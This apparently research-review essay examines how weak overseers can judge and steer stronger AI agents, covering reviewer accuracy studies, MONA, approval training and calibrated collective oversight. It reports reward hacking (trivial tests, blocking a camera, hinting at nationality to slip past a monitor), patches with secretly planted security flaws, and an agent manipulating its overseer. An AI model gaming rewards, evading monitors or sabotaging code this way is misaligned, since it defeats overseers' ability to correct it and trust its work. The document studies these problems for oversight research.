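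The strictest check used 33 comparisons between a standard method and a new, unpublished idea. The system got 21 right (63.6%). This is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a much smaller model can also learn to pick the better of two research ideas. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained Qwen3-8B on most of them. It got 77.1% of the test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. But the training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years, which made the test easier than predicting future results. On leaderboards outside language technology, the trained model did no better than GPT-5.

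Models also do better than chance on more concrete plans. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) asked them to choose between two machine learning solutions without running either.

| Judge | Pairs | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts (Wen and colleagues) | 45 | 48.9% | 50% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | same 45 | 64.4% | 25–50% |
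| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 1,585 | 77% | 25–50% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B (Mule and colleagues) | 869 | 77.1% | 25–50% |
| GPT-5 | same 869 | 61.1% | 25–50% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B, other fields | 705 | 45.7% | 25–50% |
| GPT-5, other fields | same 705 | 46.0% | 25–50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*) | 18,438 | 61.5% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | same 18,438 | 58.8% | 50% |

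The last column gives a range because the models saw each pair twice, in both orders, and had to choose the better idea both times to be marked correct. A model that guesses separately each time scores 25%, while one that sticks to its first guess scores 50%. Wen and colleagues say that untrained models do no better than random guessing, but under this rule a model that scores about 50% may have some skill.

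An accuracy of 61.5% is still too low to rely on heavily. Under the earlier formula linking accuracy to plan quality, a judge with this accuracy who chooses from a list of plans gets about a third of the improvement that a perfect judge would. A judge with 77% accuracy gets about three quarters.

The best judges learned from thousands of past results, the same kind of feedback that made small planners effective. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reviews this work and also finds that models trained on past outcomes give the best results for research ideas. AI research has many such records, but nobody has, for example, thousands of scored pairs of plans for moving billing software to TypeScript.

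The trained judges also give poor explanations for their predictions. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before each prediction, its accuracy fell to about 48%. Mule and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, and two of their models got about 71% of pairs right while giving reasons. But one model's reasons became superficial as training went on. For example, it would justify choosing an idea as the more recent one, even when neither description contained a date. An overseer using such a judge would often have to accept its verdict without understanding the basis for it.

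The judge could also gather evidence. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a judge that writes and runs small pilot experiments before choosing between two solutions. This is no longer purely advance review, but it takes much less work than carrying out both plans in full.

Models now propose better experiments than many of the people who might review them. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts directed research on eight AI problems, and the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. The best expert used 2.3 times as much computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score. The model saw the results of each experiment before designing the next, so the test measures learning from results as well as judging in advance. Even so, an expert who had to approve each of its experiments would often be overruling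 a better experimenter.

### Noise and bias

A reviewer's scores can be noisy or biased. Noisy scores are too high for some plans and too low for others with no pattern, which lowers the average quality of the plans she picks but doesn't favour one kind of plan over another. If she is biased against a kind of plan, such as an unfamiliar one, she consistently scores it too low and rejects good plans of that kind in particular.

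Suppose an executor offers ten plans, five familiar and five unfamiliar, with the same spread of quality in each group. The noisy reviewer from the earlier example, whose scores correlate 0.5 with quality, loses 0.77 standard deviations of quality and picks an unfamiliar plan half the time. A second reviewer judges quality perfectly but subtracts one standard deviation from the score of every unfamiliar plan. She loses only about 0.16 standard deviations, but she picks an unfamiliar plan only about 15% of the time. If a study measured only average quality, the second reviewer would appear much better.

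Adding reviewers reduces random error but not a bias they share. If five reviewers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 60% of the time.

The judgments of the experts that Wen and colleagues recruited seem to have been mostly noise. On average, an expert agreed with the majority of their panel 75.1% of the time. Random votes in groups of five would give 69%, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The small excess suggests that the experts had a weak shared leaning, but it didn't make the panels more accurate. They may have leaned towards mathematical complexity, which often misled them when the more complex idea was the worse one.

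Web designers show a much stronger shared bias. In an A/B test, a website shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and records which version sells more. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 practitioners to predict the winners. They agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with the actual results was about zero.

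According to Dooskin, the 15 experts were equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. The usual formula for this number is m/(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between their opinions. With r at 0.53, a thousand reviewers would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Panels of models had the same problem. Sixteen votes from a model carried about as much information as two independent votes. In a follow-up on new tests, the model's unanimous verdicts matched those of an earlier run in all 31 shared cases, but they matched the actual results slightly less often than expected by chance. Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions, which makes these unflattering results more credible. A page's sales depend on thousands of strangers, though, so it may be harder to predict whether a page will sell more than whether a software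 plan will work.

### Novel grant proposals

The best evidence of a bias against unfamiliar plans comes from science funding. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150 on a 10-point scale, without knowing who had written them. This produced 2,130 scores.

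The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Some novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. In the main estimate, a proposal at the top of the novelty scale scored about 2.7 points lower than one at the bottom.

Boudreau and colleagues found that unfamiliar work received lower scores on average, but that its scores were no more scattered. They conclude that evaluators systematically misjudge ideas from outside the established way of thinking. If such work were only harder to judge, its scores should have been more scattered but no lower on average.

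However, nobody knows how good the proposals were. The estimate covers only 689 of the scores and relies on statistical adjustments for the topic, the author's record and the format of the proposal. Without these adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points and could have been due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues also concede that very novel proposals may truly have lower expected results, in which case the reviewers would have been right to mark them down.

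In the same experiment, evaluators who worked outside the disease area gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who worked in it, probably because specialists noticed more flaws. This is a reason to expect weak overseers to be lenient. The junior engineer may be more likely than the senior architect to approve a bad plan for the billing migration, and less likely to reject a good one.

### Scores before and after the work

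Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared reviewers' scores for research ideas with scores for the finished projects in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea within a topic the researcher had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

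| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers gave the AI ideas a mean score of 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. That final difference is not statistically significant if each idea counts once (p = 0.27), so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. But the AI ideas' scores fell 1.83 points further than the human ideas' (p = 0.003), which shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas by more.

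This looks like a bias in favour of one kind of plan. It also differs from the grant results, since these reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel and still preferred them. However, the ideas were all for new ways of prompting language models, and probably few were as far from established work as the most novel medical proposals. Reviewers may have more trouble judging an executor that writes attractive plans than one whose plans look strange.

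Within each group, early effectiveness scores also barely predicted later ones, with correlations of 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. The true correlations could be a good deal higher, because there were so few ideas and noise in the later reviews would have pushed the measured correlations towards zero.

The reviewers' comments help explain what they had missed. Before the experiments, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One called an idea "pretty hard to predict" and then judged it assuming the experiments would succeed. After the experiments, nearly all the reviews discussed how well the method had performed, and many ideas had barely improved on simple alternatives.

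But some of the flaws were probably visible in the proposals. Reviewers of the finished papers complained about high computing costs, missing comparisons with well-known methods and measures that other researchers don't use. Early reviewers had hardly mentioned these problems. One AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, which a reviewer could have found out in minutes. Several others promised studies with human judges. These impressed early reviewers, but the researchers later replaced them with automatic scoring to save time and money. Si and colleagues found that leaving out all six of these ideas did not change their conclusions.

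A reviewer who checked a plan's costs, data and comparisons would therefore have caught some of the problems in advance, but she couldn't have known whether the method would work.

### Overruling a better judge

If the executor is the better judge of plans, an overseer who overrules it will usually do harm unless she has information it lacks. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied a similar situation at 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs. The companies introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked.

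The test helped, and people hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. But managers who overruled it more often made worse hires. Each standard deviation increase in how often a manager overruled the test was associated with hires staying 6–7% less time. When managers hired a red applicant first and a green or yellow one from the same pool later, the applicant they had first passed over stayed 12–14% longer. Managers' exceptions also didn't raise output per hour in the companies that measured it, so the managers were not trading longer stays for higher productivity.

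Hoffman and colleagues can't separate noise from bias in their data. In their economic model, a manager who prefers certain kinds of people makes the same bad hires as one who is overconfident about what an interview reveals. They also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where better applicants had turned down an offer.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss was 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better than the person, but when the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46.

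In one of the experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%, so the combination kept 78% of the AI's lead over the person. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Giving people an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference, so explanations alone may not be enough to make a weak overseer a good one. Debate and critique may help more.

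These experiments measure the total loss from human review, but not how much of it is noise. They also used older AI systems, and most involved choosing from a fixed set of answers rather than judging a plan. The 34 results on creative tasks, such as writing or making images, were better. They showed an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

### Rejecting disastrous plans

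Most overseers only need to stop terrible plans, which should be much easier than ranking good ones. These tests included few terrible plans. The pairs that Wen and colleagues used came from published papers, so both ideas usually worked at least tolerably, and the 45 pairs for the experts were a deliberately hard subset. In the study by Si and colleagues, only one idea turned out to be too vague to carry out.

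A reviewer who is poor at ranking plans could still be good at stopping disastrous ones. Suppose a reviewer picks the better plan in 61.5% of random pairs, and that plan quality and her errors follow normal distributions. She then picks the better plan 79% of the time when the two differ by three standard deviations in quality, and 91% when they differ by five. If she sees one plan at a time and rejects the tenth that look worst to her, she stops about 70% of plans that are five standard deviations below average.

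This reviewer could help a lot. Suppose an ordinary plan gains 1, but one plan in fifty is a disaster that loses 50. Without review, the average proposed plan loses 0.02. With this reviewer, it gains about 0.58, even though she rejects a tenth of the ordinary plans.

A 2015 study by Li and Agha, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, offers some independent evidence that reviewers know useful things. It found that reviewers' scores for scientific proposals contained information that the applicants' CVs and publication figures did not. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that their own results may not hold for more complex jobs, where a manager's private knowledge could be worth more.

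The calculation assumes, however, that the worse a plan is, the worse it looks. GPT-5's results in the tests by Mule and colleagues didn't fit that assumption. It picked the better plan in 61.9% of pairs that were about one standard deviation apart. If its errors had been normally distributed, it should have been right on about 82% of pairs that were three standard deviations apart, but it was right on only 56.0%. There were only 91 of these wider pairs, but the shortfall is too large to be due to chance. The trained Qwen3-8B was more accurate on the wider pairs (84.6%) than on the narrower ones (70.9%). Nobody has run the same comparison with human experts.

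Reviewers can probably spot some kinds of disaster in a plan but not others. If the billing agent proposes to test its new code on live customer accounts, the junior engineer will very likely stop it. But if the plan doesn't mention that the old code rounds half a cent up and the new code rounds it down, she has nothing to object to, and thousands of invoices may go out wrong.

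## Steering an agent by its overseer's approval of each step

An overseer who accepts or rejects finished plans can choose only among the plans her executor submits. Her judgement has more influence if developers train the executor on it, because the executor then learns to propose whatever she rates highly. Developers can also train this way on single steps. The executor proposes a step, the overseer rates how promising it looks, and her ratings guide the executor in place of a written plan.

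### Taking the action the overseer would rate highest

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are strong, which may not be the moves that win. Farquhar and colleagues cite approval-directed agents as a forerunner of MONA, their own method of training by approval.

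Christiano accepted that an agent steered by its overseer's approval acts on an idea only if the idea looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits its decisions. But he gave reasons to think this limit is higher than it seems. The agent is judged by the rating the overseer would give after long thought, and it can learn to predict that rating without waiting for her. An engineer might need a day to judge one design decision properly, while an agent that has learned her considered judgement could apply it hundreds of times a day.

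The overseer could also ask a copy of the agent to help her rate its actions. The help improves her ratings, better ratings train a better agent, and the better agent gives better help. Christiano called this bootstrapping and thought it could continue until technology, rather than her ability, set the limit.

Bootstrapping raises the limit by making the overseer stronger, so it doesn't show that a weak overseer is good enough. It also works only if she can use the help. If the junior engineer asks the billing agent whether its own step is worthwhile and believes the answer without checking it, her rating adds nothing to the agent's own judgment.

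The overseer's rating scale also matters, because ratings that only identify the best action leave out how much is at stake. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a bridge will hold, and believes that its overseer knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a five-minute detour only 0.01, so the agent drives across. If she would instead rate an unnecessary detour 0.999, because it wastes only five minutes, the detour has the higher expected rating and the agent takes it.

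### What MONA changes

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It keeps the numerical rewards of reinforcement learning but changes which rewards can influence a step. In situation s, at step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T)]

The first term is the reward for the current step. The bracket holds the expected rewards from all later steps, up to the last one, T, and γ, which is at most 1, can make distant rewards count for less. Because of the bracket, the agent becomes more likely to take a step that earns nothing now if it leads to reward later, even if nobody understands how.

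MONA drops the bracket and puts the overseer's opinion in its place. The agent maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose the billing agent can use its next step either to translate ten files or to read the codebase, which would later save it as much work as translating forty files. Ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually teach the agent to read first. Under MONA, the agent's reward for reading depends on how much work the engineer thinks it will save. If she guesses fifteen files' worth, the agent learns to read first, and if she guesses five, it learns to start translating. Her estimate can be far off without doing any harm, as long as it is above ten.

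The same rule removes the reward for cheating in one step to gain in a later one. If the agent weakened the test suite in its first step, it would pass more tests later, but those passes no longer count towards the first step's reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current situation, its immediate reward and its approval. The agent can still gain by making the current step look better to the overseer than it is.

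Steering an agent by approving each step only works if the approval does not depend on what happened after the step. If the overseer waits for the results and then approves whichever steps came before a success, the approval again rewards the agent for later outcomes.

An agent trained with MONA may still form long plans, just as a language model trained to predict one word at a time still writes coherent paragraphs. But training reinforces those plans only where the overseer approves of the steps, so the foresight that training adds comes from the overseer.

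### How far the agent can get beyond its overseer

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent can outperform the overseer whose approval trains it. Suppose the overseer rates each step by how well she would do if she took over immediately afterwards, and her estimates are right. Then, from any starting point, an agent that always takes the step with the highest total of reward and approval does at least as well as she would. It takes the step she would have taken unless another has a higher total.

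The robot in the two-door maze shows how small the improvement can be. The route through the nearer, lower door takes 7 moves, and the route through the upper door takes 5. Suppose the overseer always leaves the left room by the lower door out of habit, but would walk straight to the goal from either doorway. If the robot took one step towards the upper door, she would turn back and need 8 more moves, so she rates that step badly. The robot therefore uses the lower door, as she would, and misses the 5-move route.

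If the robot instead started 1 move from the upper door and 3 from the lower one, the overseer's route through the lower door would take 9 moves, 3 to the door and 6 more to the goal. The robot would need only 3, because its first move puts it in the upper doorway, where she can see that the goal is 2 moves away. A MONA agent with this overseer finds improvements one step away from her usual methods, but not ones that need several unfamiliar steps in a row.

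Bootstrapping would fix this slowly. If she learned from the robot and rated its next moves by the improved behaviour, the robot would find the upper door from two moves away in the second round and from its original starting point in the third.

A faster fix is to let the agent look further ahead for itself. In the variant that Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, the agent maximises

E[r_I(i) + γ·r_I(i+1) + … + γ^M·r_I(i+M)] + r_A(i+M+1)

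Rewards up to M steps ahead count as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning. Later rewards have no influence, and the overseer's approval takes their place. A robot that can work out its own first three moves and relies on the overseer only for the rest finds the upper door immediately.

But an agent with a longer horizon can also find any hack that fits within that horizon. A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee better results. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the step that looked best at first happened to lead to a good outcome. They still expect that longer horizons will usually produce more capable agents.

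### Coding, loans and a blocked camera

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, each built so that ordinary reinforcement learning would find a hack. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in their horizon.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to have much visible effect.

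With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that returned that answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on thorough tests it had never seen. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the unseen tests. The pattern held across ten training runs of each method.

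In a podcast interview about this result, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since they were correct and should have scored just as well. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests was only supposed to check correctness but probably also gave slightly higher scores to more thorough tests. The team had not tried a reward for correctness alone. He considers this slight preference realistic, because a person who can't judge tests well would still find it odd if they were all the same.

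MONA's success here therefore depended partly on the scorer having a little good judgement, which a weak overseer may well have. But if the scorer had rated trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA would not have favoured the thorough ones, and the result would have depended on which kind the model already tended to write.

The coding result also isn't evidence that an agent loses nothing when steered by approval, because the agent MONA beat had learned from a badly flawed measure. If the developer could have used the thorough tests as the reward, ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have done better than MONA.

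The loan task has a clearer benchmark for the performance lost. An agent summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, an applicant's cash flow agreed with the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality agreed every time. The MONA agent did about as well as is possible without using nationality. The ordinary agent did better by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, without naming either nationality. MONA's measured performance was therefore much lower, but the whole difference came from information that the designers had forbidden.

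Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the task when it detects a box falling in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and collect the reward of 1 twice. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward and the task lasts at most 50 moves, so pushing in the second box always adds more reward than the extra moves subtract.

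Farquhar and colleagues calculated perfect approval for this task and added random errors to it. With perfect approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the job properly, but with longer horizons it again blocked the camera. As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Even with large errors, it still performed well without cheating at some horizon.

A weak overseer's errors give developers a reason to lengthen the horizon, but a longer horizon lets the agent find strategies she doesn't understand, and she is less likely than a better overseer to notice if one of them is a hack. The safe range that the researchers found for noisy approval is encouraging, but they could locate it because they knew what cheating looked like in this game. The errors they tested were also random, and lengthening the horizon may not help an overseer who consistently undervalues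 one kind of step.

### From "could I finish this myself?" to real outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide how much approval a step should get, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. With methods further down the list, approval depends more on outcomes, and a wider range of plans can receive it.

| What the approval is based on | Plans that can win approval | Main weakness |
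|---|---|---|
| The overseer's prediction of how well she would finish the task herself after this step | Plans she could complete | Excludes plans that only the agent could carry out |
| Her prediction of the step's value if the agent continues | Plans whose merit she can see | She can be persuaded that a bad step is good |
| A prediction by someone better informed, such as a research team or a prediction market | Plans that the forecasters understand | They may foresee a high reward without saying that it comes from a hack |
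| The result when she completes the task herself, in a simulator or for real | Plans that leave her well placed, even if she can't say why | The agent may steer her into finishing a hack for it |
| The result when the agent completes the task in a simulator | Anything that works in the simulator | Any hack that the simulator reproduces |
| The result when the agent completes the task for real | Anything ordinary reinforcement learning can find | No protection left |

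The first two rows differ in much the same way as writing a plan and approving one. The maze overseer used the first kind of approval, and her habit of using the lower door kept the robot from the better route. With the second kind, she would only have to see that heading for the upper door would save the robot two moves. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second kind to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. They also suggest letting the agent explain a step before the overseer rates it. This could help her judge many more plans, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to mislead her.

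The paper doesn't measure how much performance each arrangement in the list gains or how much safety it loses. It does test one arrangement from the lower half of the list, in the loan task. A frozen model made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and the quality of that decision set the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model picked up the hint. Once approval depended on outcomes again, the hack returned, even though the agent was still optimising only one step.

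### When a model has to learn the overseer's opinions

Training an agent takes far more ratings than a person can give. The neural-network version of Camera Dropbox, a game with a handful of squares, took about a million training steps. At a minute per rating, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to rate them all. In practice, a model would have to learn to predict the overseer's approval from a sample of her ratings, and its mistakes would add to hers.

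Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, trained two simple statistical models on examples, one to estimate how likely a step was to belong to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate how likely it was to belong to the hack. Heath then used the difference between the two estimates as the approval.

In the data released with the original MONA experiments, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and did the job properly in 7.7%. An agent trained using MONA with perfect approval never blocked the camera and did the job properly in 99.9% of runs. Heath's best agent with learned approval never blocked it either, but did the job properly in only 11.9%.

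The loss of 88 percentage points may reflect too little training rather than imperfect approval. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, about 650 times fewer than the agents in the original data, and most of the results come from single runs. The short training also makes the agent's clean record weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails to get one box into the hole is unlikely to manage two. Heath acknowledges both problems. Measuring the effect of learned approval would require training agents on perfect and learned approval for equally long, and for long enough that the agents with perfect approval succeed.

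### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that training on approval gives up a lot of performance for no clear gain in safety. His first point was that the overseer has to predict an action's results instead of waiting to see them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, when an agent sends an email, the overseer can withhold reward until the reply arrives. If the reply is good, the reward she gives then automatically reinforces sending the email. An overseer who gives approval must judge the email when the agent sends it. Ngo thought that to train a capable agent this way, she would have to foresee every method she wants it to learn, and might need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent.

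When results take decades to arrive, someone has to predict them under either method, and the question is whether the agent or the overseer should do it. This reply is weaker for tasks like the billing migration, where results come within months and the agent could practise on old codebases in the meantime. Ngo also considered a compromise where the overseer watches the whole attempt and then approves or disapproves of each step. That would make her judgements more accurate, but, like approval based on outcomes in the loan task, it would make long-range hacks possible again.

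His next argument was mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the long-run value of an action equals its reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. Rearranging the formula shows that M satisfies this rule for the reward R. So for any agent trained on approval, there is an ordinary agent, trained on some reward, for which exactly the same behaviour is best. If that behaviour requires dangerous long-term planning in one case, it requires it in the other.

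The argument is correct, and it refutes the idea that training on single steps produces an agent that can't plan. But the reward it constructs contains only the overseer's opinions about steps, and has little in common with the rewards developers normally use, such as the share of tests passed. The trivial tests and blocked cameras came from those ordinary rewards. Ngo also noted that the equivalence assumes an agent that can't tamper with its own training.

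Ngo's objection about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates each paragraph by the book she expects it to lead to. If the agent is heading for a bestseller full of propaganda in favour of AI, she has to imagine the rest of the book to rate the first paragraph well, and the propaganda may influence her as she does. If she can't imagine the book in that much detail, she is safe from the propaganda, but she also can't reward good plans that depend on such details. His example of such a plan is building a rocket, where the overseer would need to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the design requires.

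One reply is that mistakes in approval usually do less damage than mistakes in a reward. An agent trained on a faulty reward searches over many steps for situations where the reward is most wrong. For approval to produce the same disaster, the overseer would have to misjudge a series of steps in ways that fit together. Ngo answered that the overseer's mistakes would often fit together, because she judges every paragraph by imagining the same book.

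In the interview with Filan, Lindner says he thinks a hack spread over several steps must look at least as good to the overseer at each step as an honest alternative. He grants that a superhuman system could find such a hack, but expects that the hacks a model is likely to try first will look strange to people and earn less approval. The experiments support him, but the two tasks with language models had only two steps each, and neither required the overseer to imagine a long future in detail, which is where Ngo expects problems.

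The rocket example probably overstates the difficulty. An overseer doesn't have to predict which bolts the agent needs if it can tell her which ones and why, and she can check the explanation. It is uncertain whether she would then judge well enough, because expert reviewers were close to chance when they compared research ideas in advance.

The two sides held similar views about the systems they could build at the time. Ngo preferred to train mostly on outcomes and add some supervision by approval. Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of 2025 and advised against using MONA on them. They proposed it for later systems whose hacks people could no longer detect.

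### Several weak overseers at run time

Approval can also constrain an agent that has already finished its training. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight, in which a group of weaker overseers scores each action that a strong agent proposes. One of the options is always a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. The system picks the action with the highest value of

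U(a) − λ·Δ(a)

U is the agent's own score for the action. Δ is the penalty, found by taking the absolute difference between each overseer's scores for the action and the baseline, then adding these up across all overseers. λ sets how much the overseers count.

After each decision, the system observes the harm done, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds η × (harm − α) to λ, where α is the average rate of harm the user will tolerate and η sets how quickly the system reacts. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful action and gradually less cautious over a run of harmless ones. This outcome feedback changes only how much weight the overseers get, not the agent itself.

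An action beats the baseline only while λ is below the action's advantage in U divided by its penalty. If the agent scores an action 0.5 above the baseline and the penalty, which is the sum of the overseers' differences, is 2, the action no longer beats the baseline once λ reaches 0.25. When λ reaches λ*, the highest such ratio over all situations and actions, the agent always takes the baseline action. The method assumes that the baseline is harmless, so harm stops at that point and λ begins to fall again.

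That threshold is what makes a guarantee possible. After n decisions, the average harm is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ. With λ* at 1, λ₀ at 0 and η at 0.3, the second term is about 1.4 percentage points after 300 decisions, and it keeps shrinking. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary. It also holds for poor overseers, provided they give every other action at least a slightly different score from the baseline. If their scores barely distinguish harmful actions from the baseline, λ simply has to rise further, and the agent loses more good actions along with the bad ones.

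Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software bugs. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a middling one and a minimal one, which served as the baseline. For half of the thorough patches, on average, Sonnet had secret instructions to insert a security flaw. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing it and four random files from the project.

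The table's last column is a comparison calculated from the results for the two extremes. It shows what a system without overseers would achieve if it chose at random between the thorough patch and the minimal one, with the odds set so that it let through the same share of flaws.

| Tolerated rate of flaws (α) | Patches with a planted flaw | Bugs fixed | Bugs fixed by choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
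| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% | – |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The method kept the rate of flaws close to its target, as the theory predicts, but it did so mostly by falling back on the minimal patch. With a 5% target, the system kept only 14% of the thorough patches' advantage over the minimal ones. It also fixed only one to four more bugs out of 300 than random choice would have, so the overseers' judgement contributed very little.

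No overseer could safely have gained all of that advantage, because more than half of the thorough patches contained a flaw. If the flaws don't affect whether a patch works, a perfect reviewer who used the thorough patch when it was clean and the minimal one otherwise would fix roughly 20% of the bugs without letting any flaws through. The method fixed that many only when it let through flaws in 21% of cases, so better overseers could recover much of the loss.

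Constraining the agent reduced its performance less in a text-based adventure game, where the harm was avoidable unethical behaviour. An unconstrained agent averaged 54.0 points, and an agent that always took the most ethical action averaged 35.0. The constrained agent averaged 55.5 points with a target of 15% violations, 49.0 with a target of 10%, and 39.5 with a target of 5%. These averages come from ten runs each and vary by several points, but they suggest that moderate caution lowered the score in this game much less than strict caution did. Overman and Bayati warn that a limit on average harm is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

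The penalty may be a particular problem for unusual plans because it ignores whether overseers score a plan above or below the baseline. The method takes this from earlier work on avoiding side effects, where penalising any large change helps to remove an agent's incentive to protect or manipulate particular abilities. If all ten overseers score a brilliant patch 0.5 above the baseline, its penalty is 5, the same as if they had all scored it 0.5 below. A slightly suspicious patch that they all score 0.1 below the baseline has a penalty of only 1. As λ rises, the agent would reject the brilliant patch first unless its own score for that patch were much higher.

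## Whether plans an overseer can follow leave out the best strategies

Penalising unusual plans sacrifices little performance if the best plans are usually ordinary, but *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that they are not. The paper criticises "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's action before anyone has seen its effects. Silver and Sutton write that training on such ratings usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance because "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater".

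They want agents to learn from measured consequences instead. A person can still supply the measurement, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. An expert who only rates the recipe is prejudging it. To show how prejudgement can limit an agent, they imagine training one on the human thought of earlier periods. An agent trained a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one trained 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. In their view, people got past each way of thinking only by testing ideas against the world.

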